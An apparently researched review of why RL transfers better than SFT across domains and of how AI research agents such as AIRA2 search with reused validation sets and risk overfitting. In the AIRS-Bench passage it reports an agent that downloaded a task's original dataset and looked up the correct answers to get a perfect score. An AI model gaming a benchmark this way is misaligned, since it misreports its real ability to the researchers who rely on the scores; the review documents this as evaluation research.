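In a small experiment with images of digits, where many labels counted as correct, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would move the network least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL did. This is strong evidence that the distance the network moves matters and that imitation is not harmful in itself. It also suggests that choosing better examples could improve SFT. For models that handle images and text, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap with RL.

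Measurements by Huan and colleagues fit this account. On mathematics problems, the divergence from the original model was 0.084 after RL and 0.372 after one version of SFT. On instruction-following tasks, which were not part of the training, the figures were 0.019 and 0.283.

### Two models with opposite results

If RL preserved breadth in general, it should do so in different models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models by RL on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, which came from Huan and colleagues' collection. One was Qwen3-14B-Base. The other was Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already learned to follow instructions. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

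| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

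On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions. Both got worse on four others, including two safety tests. Results also differed between experiments on the same model. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, RL on nearly the same problems raised Qwen's IFEval score by 0.8 points and its HaluEval score by 5.0, but in this experiment those scores fell by 6.6 and 6.7 points.

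SFT still did more damage, lowering Gemma's score on all 14 tests and Qwen's on ten. Cheng, Huang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to the teacher, Qwen3-32B, whose solutions resemble what a Qwen model would write anyway. But the comparison with RL is not entirely even, because the SFT model had learned more mathematics. SFT raised Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME competition to 63.0%, while RL raised it only to 33.1%. On GPQA-Diamond, SFT beat RL by almost nine points. Both SFT models scored zero on a science test that limited answers to 4,096 tokens. They had learned from long worked solutions, so they may have reached the limit before giving an answer.

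Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer a theory for why transfer varies so much. In their mathematical model, a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training changes how likely it is to pick each strategy, and these changes carry over to similar problems in other domains. In an idealised limit, RL keeps all the strategies tied for the most support across the training problems, in their original proportions, and drops the rest. SFT keeps only the strategies that appear most often in the demonstrations.

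Suppose that on some new task the original model uses strategy A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. A and B both solve every training problem, but the demonstrations use only B. If the model carries out every strategy perfectly, its success rates on the new task are:

| Strategies that work on the new task | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 62.5% | 0% |
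| B | 30% | 37.5% | 100% |
| B and C | 50% | 37.5% | 100% |
| C | 20% | 0% | 0% |

SFT trains the model to rely entirely on the teacher's strategy, which is why it can either beat RL or fail badly. RL changes the model less as long as strategy A or B works, but it can also eliminate the only strategy that works on a new task. The training problems, especially those most similar to the new task, determine which strategies the model keeps. How often the original model used each strategy determines only how often the trained model uses those that remain, but this is enough for the same training problems to help one model and hurt another. In practice, training stops well short of this limit, and the theory also assumes that the training problems do not influence one another.

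### What pretraining already contains

Another account holds that transfer depends mainly on the target domain. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B by RL on mathematics, code or logic puzzles. They used two sets of mathematics problems. One contained general problems, and the other was CountDown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. These are the results for the base model, in per cent:

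| Training | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.48 | 67.46 | 9.07 |
| General mathematics | 29.79 | 60.60 | 24.08 |
| CountDown | 52.38 | 29.59 | 21.13 |

On average, training on mathematics seems to help with puzzles and hurt coding, but the effect differs between individual tests. After general mathematics training, the model's score rose from 70% to 82% on one coding test and fell from 65% to 39% on the other. Most of the improvement in puzzles came from logic-grid problems, where the base model had scored 0.3%. Training on code raised that score even more, to 31%, but lowered the score on the other kind of puzzle. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions started at 31.5% on the grids, and mathematics training lowered this slightly. The base model may therefore have improved on the grids mainly by learning to present its answers properly.

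The evidence of transfer is better for the other kind of puzzle, in which the model works out who is lying. Mathematics training raised the instruction-following model's score on these puzzles from 10% to about 25%. Code training improved the instruction-following model on most other tasks but made the base model worse on most of them. Li, Pan and colleagues suspect that the rigid format of the code data made the base model's answers harder to extract in other tasks.

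In a comparison of six domains, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found that models got better at mathematics, code and science after RL in other domains. Logic, simulating programs and reading tables barely improved without training on those tasks themselves. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a similar pattern with Qwen3-4B-Base and 5,000 problems per domain. The table gives the final scores in per cent:

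| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores at the start | 36–42 | 8–11 | 20–22 | 2–3 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 19.6 | 30.3 | 5.9 |
| Science | 62.6 | 36.9 | 25.9 | 3.9 |
| Logic | 60.6 | 21.5 | 97.7 | 6.2 |
| Puzzles | 58.4 | 29.2 | 32.9 | 29.0 |

Each of the four kinds of training raised the mathematics score by at least 18 points, but only training on logic greatly improved the logic score. Both groups suggest that the models had seen a lot of mathematics during pretraining and much less of this kind of logic. If so, RL in almost any domain could bring out existing mathematical ability, while logic would have to be learned. This is a conjecture, because neither group measured what the pretraining data contained.

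The science column also shows how better formatting can look like transfer. The test has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The model started far below that and was still below it after training on mathematics or logic. Its gains of 9 and 13 points may come from putting more answers in the right format rather than from knowing more science.

The difficulty of the training problems also matters. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues replaced a mixed set of mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, the score on the AIME competition rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but the score on an easy coding test fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Scores on harder tasks in other domains changed little or improved.

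Even code and science do not always benefit from training in other domains. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics from the same collection. The models improved on mathematics tests of every difficulty but hardly at all in code or science, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. The results may differ because Cheng, Hao and colleagues reported each run at the point where its average over all tasks was highest, which favours versions of the model that transfer well.

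In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) tested the importance of pretraining by giving models with random weights about 100 billion tokens of SFT on worked solutions in either mathematics or code. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on code this way solved 51.0% of problems in a competitive programming test, compared with 60.3% for a pretrained model after the same SFT. The models without pretraining could not transfer between mathematics and code, and the pretrained ones failed in much the same way. Pretraining on both domains is therefore not enough to ensure transfer, at least after so much SFT in only one of them. The experiment did not include RL, which requires a model that already gets some answers right.

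### The order of training

The order in which a model meets two domains can matter as much as which domains they are. Yang, Wang and colleagues trained their model on mathematics and science one after the other, with these results:

| Training | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 82.8% | – |
| Science only | – | 38.3% |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3% | 40.8% |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8% | 25.4% |

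Forgetting can explain why the science score was so low when the model learned mathematics second. But the mathematics score was also five points lower than with mathematics alone, and forgetting cannot explain that because mathematics was the most recent subject. Starting with science must have made the model worse at learning mathematics, much as training on the first half of the photographs harmed the warm-started image classifiers. The reverse order did not cause this harm, so early training in another domain does not always impair later learning.

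With three domains, the differences were larger. Training on logic, then mathematics, then science gave an average score of 69%. The reverse order gave 56%, and its logic score was 64% rather than 87%, even though logic came last. Mixing all three from the start gave the best average, 72%, with a logic score of 95%, though sequential training was still slightly better for mathematics. In the six-domain comparison, mixed training also matched or beat training on any one domain, but the mixed set was six times as large.

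### Flatness and long pretraining

Pretraining can also affect transfer through the kind of minimum it reaches. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained language models on simplified data until they reached the lowest possible pretraining loss. Models with the same loss still differed in how well they learned later tasks, and those in flatter minima tended to do better. Training past the point where the loss stopped falling also improved performance on later tasks. This is some of the most direct evidence linking flat minima to transfer, since models with equal loss cannot differ because of their loss. But it is a correlation on artificial data, and the loss of a large language model on real text never reaches its minimum.

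Longer pretraining seems to have the opposite effect in some real models. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* reports that a model with one billion parameters did worse after instruction training if it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. The researchers found that longer pretraining had made the weights more sensitive, so changes of the same size did more damage. One would expect weights to be more sensitive at a sharper point in the loss landscape, so both studies link flatness to easier adaptation. Their results differ on whether further training makes a model flatter, perhaps because the loss had already reached its minimum in one case and was still falling in the other.

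Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' later experiments on eight languages support the same conclusion, though the effects were small. But Hassid and colleagues' results show that long pretraining is still far better than very little. Their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. After SFT on mathematics, it scored 90.1% on MATH-500, compared with 70.4% for a model pretrained on only 10 billion tokens. They did not test any amount in between, so stopping at 2 trillion might have been even better.

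### How much exploration contributes

RL and SFT differ in several ways, including who writes the answers, whether training penalises wrong answers, and how far the model moves from its starting point. Any of these could cause a difference in transfer, and few of the experiments vary exploration alone. It is also unclear whether RL explores more, since a teacher's solutions can expose the model to answers it would almost never have tried. If moving away from the original model causes forgetting, RL has the advantage because its search stays close to that model.

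RL does not fully preserve variety either. Cheng, Huang and colleagues used a language model to classify the strategies in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after it. They did not count strategies after SFT, so these figures do not show whether RL or SFT narrows a model more. About 13% of the answers after RL used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 attempts, though a larger sample might have included it. Although the average number of strategies fell, mathematics training raised the share of problems that Qwen could solve within 1,024 attempts in BoxNet, a task outside mathematics, from 34% to 51%.

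On-policy distillation helps separate the effect of the model's own sampling from the other differences. The student model writes its own answers, as in RL, but a teacher model scores every token. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) compared teachers that came from the same base model as the student with teachers that did not. With a related teacher, training on mathematics brought the student close to the teacher's level in programming too. With an unrelated teacher, training on mathematics helped programming much less than training on programming did. The students sampled their own answers in both cases, so sampling alone does not ensure broad transfer. Li, Kong and colleagues suggest that related models are more compatible, which fits the evidence on distance.

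Broad transfer can also do harm. One related teacher model was good at mathematics but worse than its student at science. Training with this teacher lowered the student's science score below its starting level, even when all the training problems were mathematical.

The closest thing to a direct test of exploration is another experiment by Chu and colleagues. They varied how many times the model could answer and receive feedback on each hand in the card game, keeping the total amount of computing the same. These are the gains under the new card values:

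| Maximum attempts per hand | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2.15 |
| 5 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 5.99 |

This result supports the hypothesis, because more attempts let the model try other expressions after a failure. But the feedback also gave the model more information about each mistake. Repeated checking was also part of both the training and the test, so some of the gain may come from having more chances to answer in the test.

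## AI research agents that search with a reused validation set

An AI research agent is a language model that does machine learning research by itself. It writes a training program, runs it, scores the model on a validation set and uses the score to choose what to try next. After many rounds, it submits the model with the best score. Because every choice depends on the same validation examples, the search can overfit to them even if no model trains on them. In recent experiments, there was little overfitting of this kind when the agents had no control over the scoring. Wider exploration helped on some tasks, but on average a simple greedy search did almost as well as the best of the more elaborate ones.

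### The best of a hundred equal models

Suppose an agent has trained 100 models, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores them on 1,000 validation examples. Chance typically shifts a score by √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If the models err independently, the best of the 100 scores lies on average 2.5 such standard deviations above the true accuracy. The winner therefore appears to be about 83% accurate, but on new data it will get 80%. This is how much the best score overstates accuracy, in percentage points, for other numbers of models and examples:

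| Models tried | 1,000 validation examples | 10,000 validation examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 1.5 |

So far the search has produced a misleading score but not a bad choice, because all 100 models are equally good. Now suppose one of them has a true accuracy of 82%. With 1,000 validation examples, it gets the highest score about 19% of the time, because one of the other 99 usually scores higher by chance. With 10,000 examples, this rises to about 99%. Exploring more widely therefore helps little if the validation set is too small to identify the good models.

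Independent errors are close to the worst case for comparing two models. If two models with 80% accuracy make independent errors, exactly one of them is right on 32% of examples, and chance typically shifts the gap between their scores by 1.8 points. An agent's models are often variations on one another. If exactly one of two such models is right on only 5% of examples, chance typically shifts the gap by 0.7 points, because the choice of validation examples mostly raises or lowers both scores together.

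Research agents are commonly tested on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. Toledo and colleagues (2025) used it in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* to measure how much imperfect selection lowers agents' results. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) report in *AIRA2* that, in that study, choosing each final model by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. No real agent could do this, because the test answers are secret. The figure also overstates the damage from overfitting, since choosing by test score favours models that were lucky on the test set. With the 100 equal models above, choosing this way would appear to gain three points even though no model was better than another.

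### How AIRA2 searches

AIRA2, an agent from Meta, uses an evolutionary search. It keeps a record of the solutions it has scored and repeatedly picks one as a parent. A language model tries to improve the parent or, in 15% of cases, to combine two parents. Eight workers do this at once, each with its own graphics processor (GPU), and they can run small tests and fix errors before submitting a new solution.

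If there are N solutions and the best has rank 1, the probability of picking the solution with rank r is proportional to

(N − r + 1)^(1/T).

This is the exponential formula for choosing between options, with ln(N − r + 1) as the reward and T as the temperature. Hambardzumyan and colleagues set T to 0.2, which raises N − r + 1 to the fifth power. With ten solutions, the probabilities are:

| Rank | T = 0.2 | T = 1 |
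|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 18% |
| 2 | 27% | 16% |
| 3 | 15% | 15% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.0005% | 1.8% |

Even at a fixed T, the search becomes less concentrated as solutions accumulate. With 100 solutions and T = 0.2, the best one has a 6% chance of being the next parent, and there is a 47% chance that the parent comes from the top ten. Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose ranks because the scale of scores varies widely between competitions. Ranks also limit the influence of an outlier, since a solution's rank doesn't depend on how far it is ahead of the next one.

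In a competition to predict magnetic interactions between pairs of atoms, the search benefited from returning to a solution that did not have the best score. A worker had added a second prediction task to a good model, and the score fell. A strictly greedy search would have discarded the change. The next worker saw from the logs that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the model was still improving, so it trained a larger model for longer. The result earned a bronze medal, and later refinements reached gold.

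AIRA2 divides the labelled data once, before the search begins, to keep the scores reliable. The workers train on 80% of it. A separate program scores every solution on another 10%, the search set, and gives the workers only the score. AIRA2 uses the last 10% only to choose the final solution.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 on 30 of the competitions, with three runs of each. Their main measure is the percentile rank, roughly the percentage of human entrants that the agent would have beaten. These are the averages, with standard errors of three to four points:

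| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, Gemini 3.1 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| Full system, Gemini 3.0 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| One GPU, Gemini 3.0 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| No parents, Gemini 3.0 | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Agents score themselves, Gemini 3.0 | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The strongest competing agent, CobraAgent, reached 72.7 after 24 hours on one GPU. AIRA2 did about as well after three hours on eight GPUs, which is the fairer comparison because both runs used 24 GPU-hours. CobraAgent also won medals in 79% of its runs, compared with 72% for AIRA2 after 24 hours.

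In the version without parents, eight workers started from scratch every time and the system kept the best result, so the search was broad but never built on what it found. It improved quickly at first but gained only about one point between 24 and 72 hours, and ended close to the version that used parents and a single GPU. Extra exploration therefore helped only when combined with exploitation.

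Some of the progress over time may come from memorised solutions rather than research. Many winning Kaggle solutions are public, so the language model may have been trained on them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that a longer search could simply give it more chances to recall one.

### Overfitting or noisy scoring

Earlier studies found that agents' test results got worse when the search ran too long, and attributed this to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that the cause was noise in the scoring. They first recreated the earlier conditions by letting each agent split the data and score its own models. Performance peaked early and then declined very slightly. Between 24 and 72 hours, the average percentile rank fell by half a point, but the share of medals rose by one point.

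With fixed data and outside scoring, performance kept improving. The advantage calculated from the table is 15 points after 24 hours and 20 after 72, although the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. To test whether the agent was still overfitting the search set, Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared choosing the final solution by its search-set score with choosing it using the untouched data. If the search had overfitted badly, the first method should have produced clearly worse test results. The difference was marginal, and test results improved throughout the run with either method.

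This is good evidence that the agents were not memorising the search set. But choosing a model because it had an easy validation split is also overfitting, since it raises the score without improving performance on new data. When every model gets its own split, luck varies from model to model, much as it does for the 100 independent models above. On a fixed split, similar models share most of their luck, so the better one is more likely to be chosen. The experiment therefore suggests that overfitting occurs when each model gets its own split, and that a fixed split prevents most of it. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that overfitting to the fixed set may still become a problem as agents get more computing time.

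Faulty code can also produce false scores. In a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, one agent stored the correct labels as text but configured the scoring function for numbers. The function returned an error of exactly zero, a perfect score, whatever the model predicted. A search guided by this score would treat the solution as unbeatable and keep building on it.

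AIRA2's protocol changed several things at once, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the fixed split from that of preventing such errors. The separate data for the final choice seem to have mattered least. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes a Huawei agent that chooses its final answer by the best validation score seen during the search. The agent won medals in 70% of its runs on all 75 competitions, with 24 hours for each.

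Hiding the labels does not prevent cheating if an agent can find the answers elsewhere. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent research, the agent AIRA2 beat the best recorded result on 11. Hambardzumyan and colleagues checked the code and found problems with five of these. On a task that involved answering questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, built a table of the correct answers and looked them up. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a previous best of 0.78. The other six successes were mostly on tasks where the agent had to train its models from scratch.

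### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

People have reused machine learning benchmarks for years with surprisingly little overfitting, possibly because successful strategies are short. A researcher may look at thousands of scores, but the resulting method might be just a standard network with a particular optimiser and learning rate. That description is too short to encode the peculiarities of a validation set.

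The mathematics behind this is the classical bound for a learner that picks one of M functions, with descriptions in place of functions. Suppose there is a list of M possible descriptions, fixed before anyone looks at the validation set, and each description determines one model. For losses between 0 and 1, the probability that a given model's average loss on n validation examples differs from its true loss by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The probability that this happens for any of the M models is at most M times as large. If we set that product equal to δ and solve for ε, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ every difference is at most

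√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n)).

The formula depends on the number of descriptions the agent could have ended up with, not on the number of models it tried.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested whether agents' strategies are this short. One agent, the explorer, searched for good models on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, and saw each model's validation score. A second agent summarised the strategy behind each new best model in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third, the reproducer, received only this summary and the training data, and had to rebuild the model. All three agents were instances of Claude Opus.

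At both lengths, 38 of 41 summaries let the reproducer come within 5% of the explorer's validation result or beat it. One language modelling strategy kept its performance with summaries as short as 16 tokens but lost it at eight, when the summary no longer included details such as the batch size. Without a summary, reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the short summaries did convey useful information.

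However, the 5% margin makes this test lenient on some tasks. On census data and film reviews, the best models were about 82% and 94% accurate, so a reproducer could pass with 78% and 90%. Reproducers given no summary averaged 79% and 91%. The result is more convincing for a task with synthetic gene data, where the explorer's accuracy started at 57% and similar searches reached about 75%.

The formula also gives a weak guarantee here. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^160 possible messages of up to 32 tokens. For 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence, the bound is 19 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues point out that the bound treats every string of tokens as equally likely, whereas real summaries use a small stock of technical shorthand. A PAC-Bayes bound with a suitable prior could be much tighter, but nobody has yet worked out which prior to use. Even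 so, 32 tokens cannot hold all the validation answers. A message of that length carries at most 532 bits, enough to label 160 of the 5,000 images if there are ten categories.

### One bit of feedback

Bertran and colleagues obtained a stronger guarantee by limiting what the explorer could learn from the validation set. After each model, it learned only whether the score was the best so far. If the explorer may try 50 models and stops after seven improvements, the first model always counts as an improvement, and the other six can fall among the remaining 49 attempts in about 14 million ways, far fewer than 10^160. With 5,000 examples, the bound is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh, and it holds for all seven at once with 95% confidence.

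A tighter version of the bound for classification tasks gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points. Validation accuracy actually differed from accuracy on data the explorer never saw by 0 to 1.9 points. Some of the intervals did not overlap, which shows that later models were really better than earlier ones.

Bertran and colleagues found that, on all eight tasks, the explorer did at least as well on unseen data with this restriction as with full scores. They suggest that the agent mostly chooses between strategies with large effects, so knowing the exact size of an improvement adds little.

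Short strategies and large validation sets probably both helped keep overfitting low in these searches. The validation sets for the classification tasks had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples. For 100 models that each have a true accuracy of 94%, the best score on 5,000 examples would overstate accuracy by only about 0.8 percentage points, even if the models' errors were independent.

### Overfitting on purpose

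If short descriptions cannot encode the peculiarities of a validation set, gains that depend on them should disappear in reproduction. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers full access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. For some tasks they also made the validation set much smaller (200 images for CIFAR-10, for example) or added wrong labels.

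The explorers soon began to train on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. At all 38, reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to come within 5% of the explorer. They also failed at six of the other 64, so this test for overfitting caught all the overfitted models and wrongly flagged 9% of the rest.

These cases were blatant. The reproducers had no validation data, so they could not have copied a strategy of training on it, however long the summary. The test would be less likely to catch a model selected through ordinary luck. In the example of 100 equal models, the winner scores about 83.2% and a faithful reproduction about 80%, a relative difference of 3.8%, which is below the 5% threshold.

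### When greedy search is enough

Even if overfitting is under control, researchers must still decide how widely an agent should search. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 18 research problems, such as making a classifier fairer or protecting the privacy of its training data. Each agent started from a working program and had 100 steps to improve it. All of them used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same code-editing tool, so they differed mainly in how they searched. Only the program with the best validation score was then tested on unseen data.

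Autoresearch, the simplest agent, keeps a change if the validation score improves and otherwise discards it. AI Scientist v2 searches a tree of alternatives and keeps notes on what has worked. Zou and colleagues divided the tasks into those where improvements were plentiful and those where they were rare. The table gives the average improvement, for most tasks as a fraction of the full range of the score:

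| Agent | Type of search | All tasks | Plentiful | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Greedy, then branching | 0.208 | 0.345 | 0.071 |
| AI Scientist v2 | Tree | 0.193 | 0.318 | 0.067 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy | 0.192 | 0.349 | 0.035 |
| AIDE | Tree | 0.178 | 0.300 | 0.056 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary | 0.151 | 0.239 | 0.062 |
| AI Scientist v1 | Separate ideas | 0.132 | 0.231 | 0.033 |
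| AIRA, a predecessor of AIRA2 | Tree | 0.132 | 0.219 | 0.044 |

The greedy agent came first where improvements were plentiful and sixth of seven where they were rare. When most small changes help, a greedy agent probably does well because it wastes no steps on alternatives. When almost none help, it probably gets stuck because it discards every program that does not immediately improve the score, including those that might lead to something better.

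Zou and colleagues built AdaptiveSearch to use this pattern. It starts with a greedy search. If its best validation score has hardly risen for 50 steps, it starts up to three branches from its best programs so far, each beginning with a different kind of idea. It did well on both groups of tasks and had the highest overall average.

The evidence for this account is suggestive at best. The grouping of tasks depends on how much the agents themselves improved, so it is partly circular and could not have been made in advance. About 60% of AI Scientist v2's average lead over Autoresearch in the rare group comes from one task, in which a classifier must ignore misleading colours in pictures of digits, and results on that task varied greatly between runs. AdaptiveSearch had another advantage, because part of its guidance used a measurement from the earlier agents' runs on the same tasks.

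Wider search did not consistently lead to more overfitting. The average absolute difference between validation and test improvement was 0.025 for AI Scientist v2, 0.033 for Autoresearch and 0.045 for OpenEvolve. These differences are not negligible, at between 13% and 30% of each agent's average test improvement.

### Why the link with diversity disappeared

Zou and colleagues had reached a different conclusion with the first version of the benchmark, posted in October 2025. They reported that agents that tried more diverse programs achieved better results. To measure diversity, they used a neural network to turn each program into a list of numbers, so that programs with a similar structure lie close together. An agent's diversity is the average distance of its programs from their centre. It was positively correlated with performance on five of eight tasks. The correlation was 0.84 for a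 task about learning without forgetting and 0.63 for one about learning from few examples, though on some tasks the evidence was weak.

The 2026 version uses the same formula under the name "exploration spread". Across 324 runs, its correlation with test improvement was 0.09, which could easily be chance (p = 0.09), and the correlation for a count of clearly different programs was 0.01. Zou and colleagues do not discuss the change, but the two designs differ in ways that could explain it.

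In the first version, the agents did not all use the same language models or do the same amount of work. AI Scientist and AIDE each ran with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Code had by far the lowest diversity, but it also stopped after only 7% of its steps. An agent that makes seven attempts will usually produce less varied programs than one that makes 100, and its best result will usually be worse. The correlation may therefore partly reflect how much work each agent did. In the second version, all the agents used the same model and ran for the same number of steps.

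The first version also measured an agent's performance by the best test score among all its programs. This rewards variety directly, because the best score tends to be higher when scores are more spread out. In the second version, the agent had to choose its best program by validation score and got one test result for it, so a lucky test score on another program no longer counted.

The newer result does not rule out a benefit from diversity. The first version calculated a separate correlation for each task, while the second combined all 18 tasks. Typical improvements ranged from about 0.01 on one task to 0.9 on another, and differences that large could hide a moderate effect of diversity within each task.

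Two other measures had weak but statistically significant correlations with performance in the newer version. Agents that moved further from the original program did slightly better (0.12), as did agents whose changes were concentrated in fewer directions (0.14). With twelve measures tested, one false positive would not be surprising. Reaching a first improvement early had a stronger correlation with performance (0.29).

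### Choosing the next experiment

A search also depends on the quality of individual ideas. Replacing Gemini 3.0 with Gemini 3.1 raised AIRA2's percentile rank after 24 hours by 9.7 points, while building on parent solutions instead of starting from scratch raised it by 7.8. Letting workers test and debug their programs before submitting them helped mainly when time was short. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that workers that had to write each solution in one go were 5.5 points behind after three hours but 2.3 behind after 72. They think the evolutionary search made up for much of the difference because it passes the output and error messages of one attempt on to the next.

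Zou and colleagues compared three language models by running Autoresearch with each on the same 18 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved the largest average improvement. GPT-5.4 came close, but its gains came late and its average depended on occasional large ones. Claude Opus 4.6 reached its best programs earliest but finished behind Gemini, so the model that does best in a short trial may not do best in a longer search.
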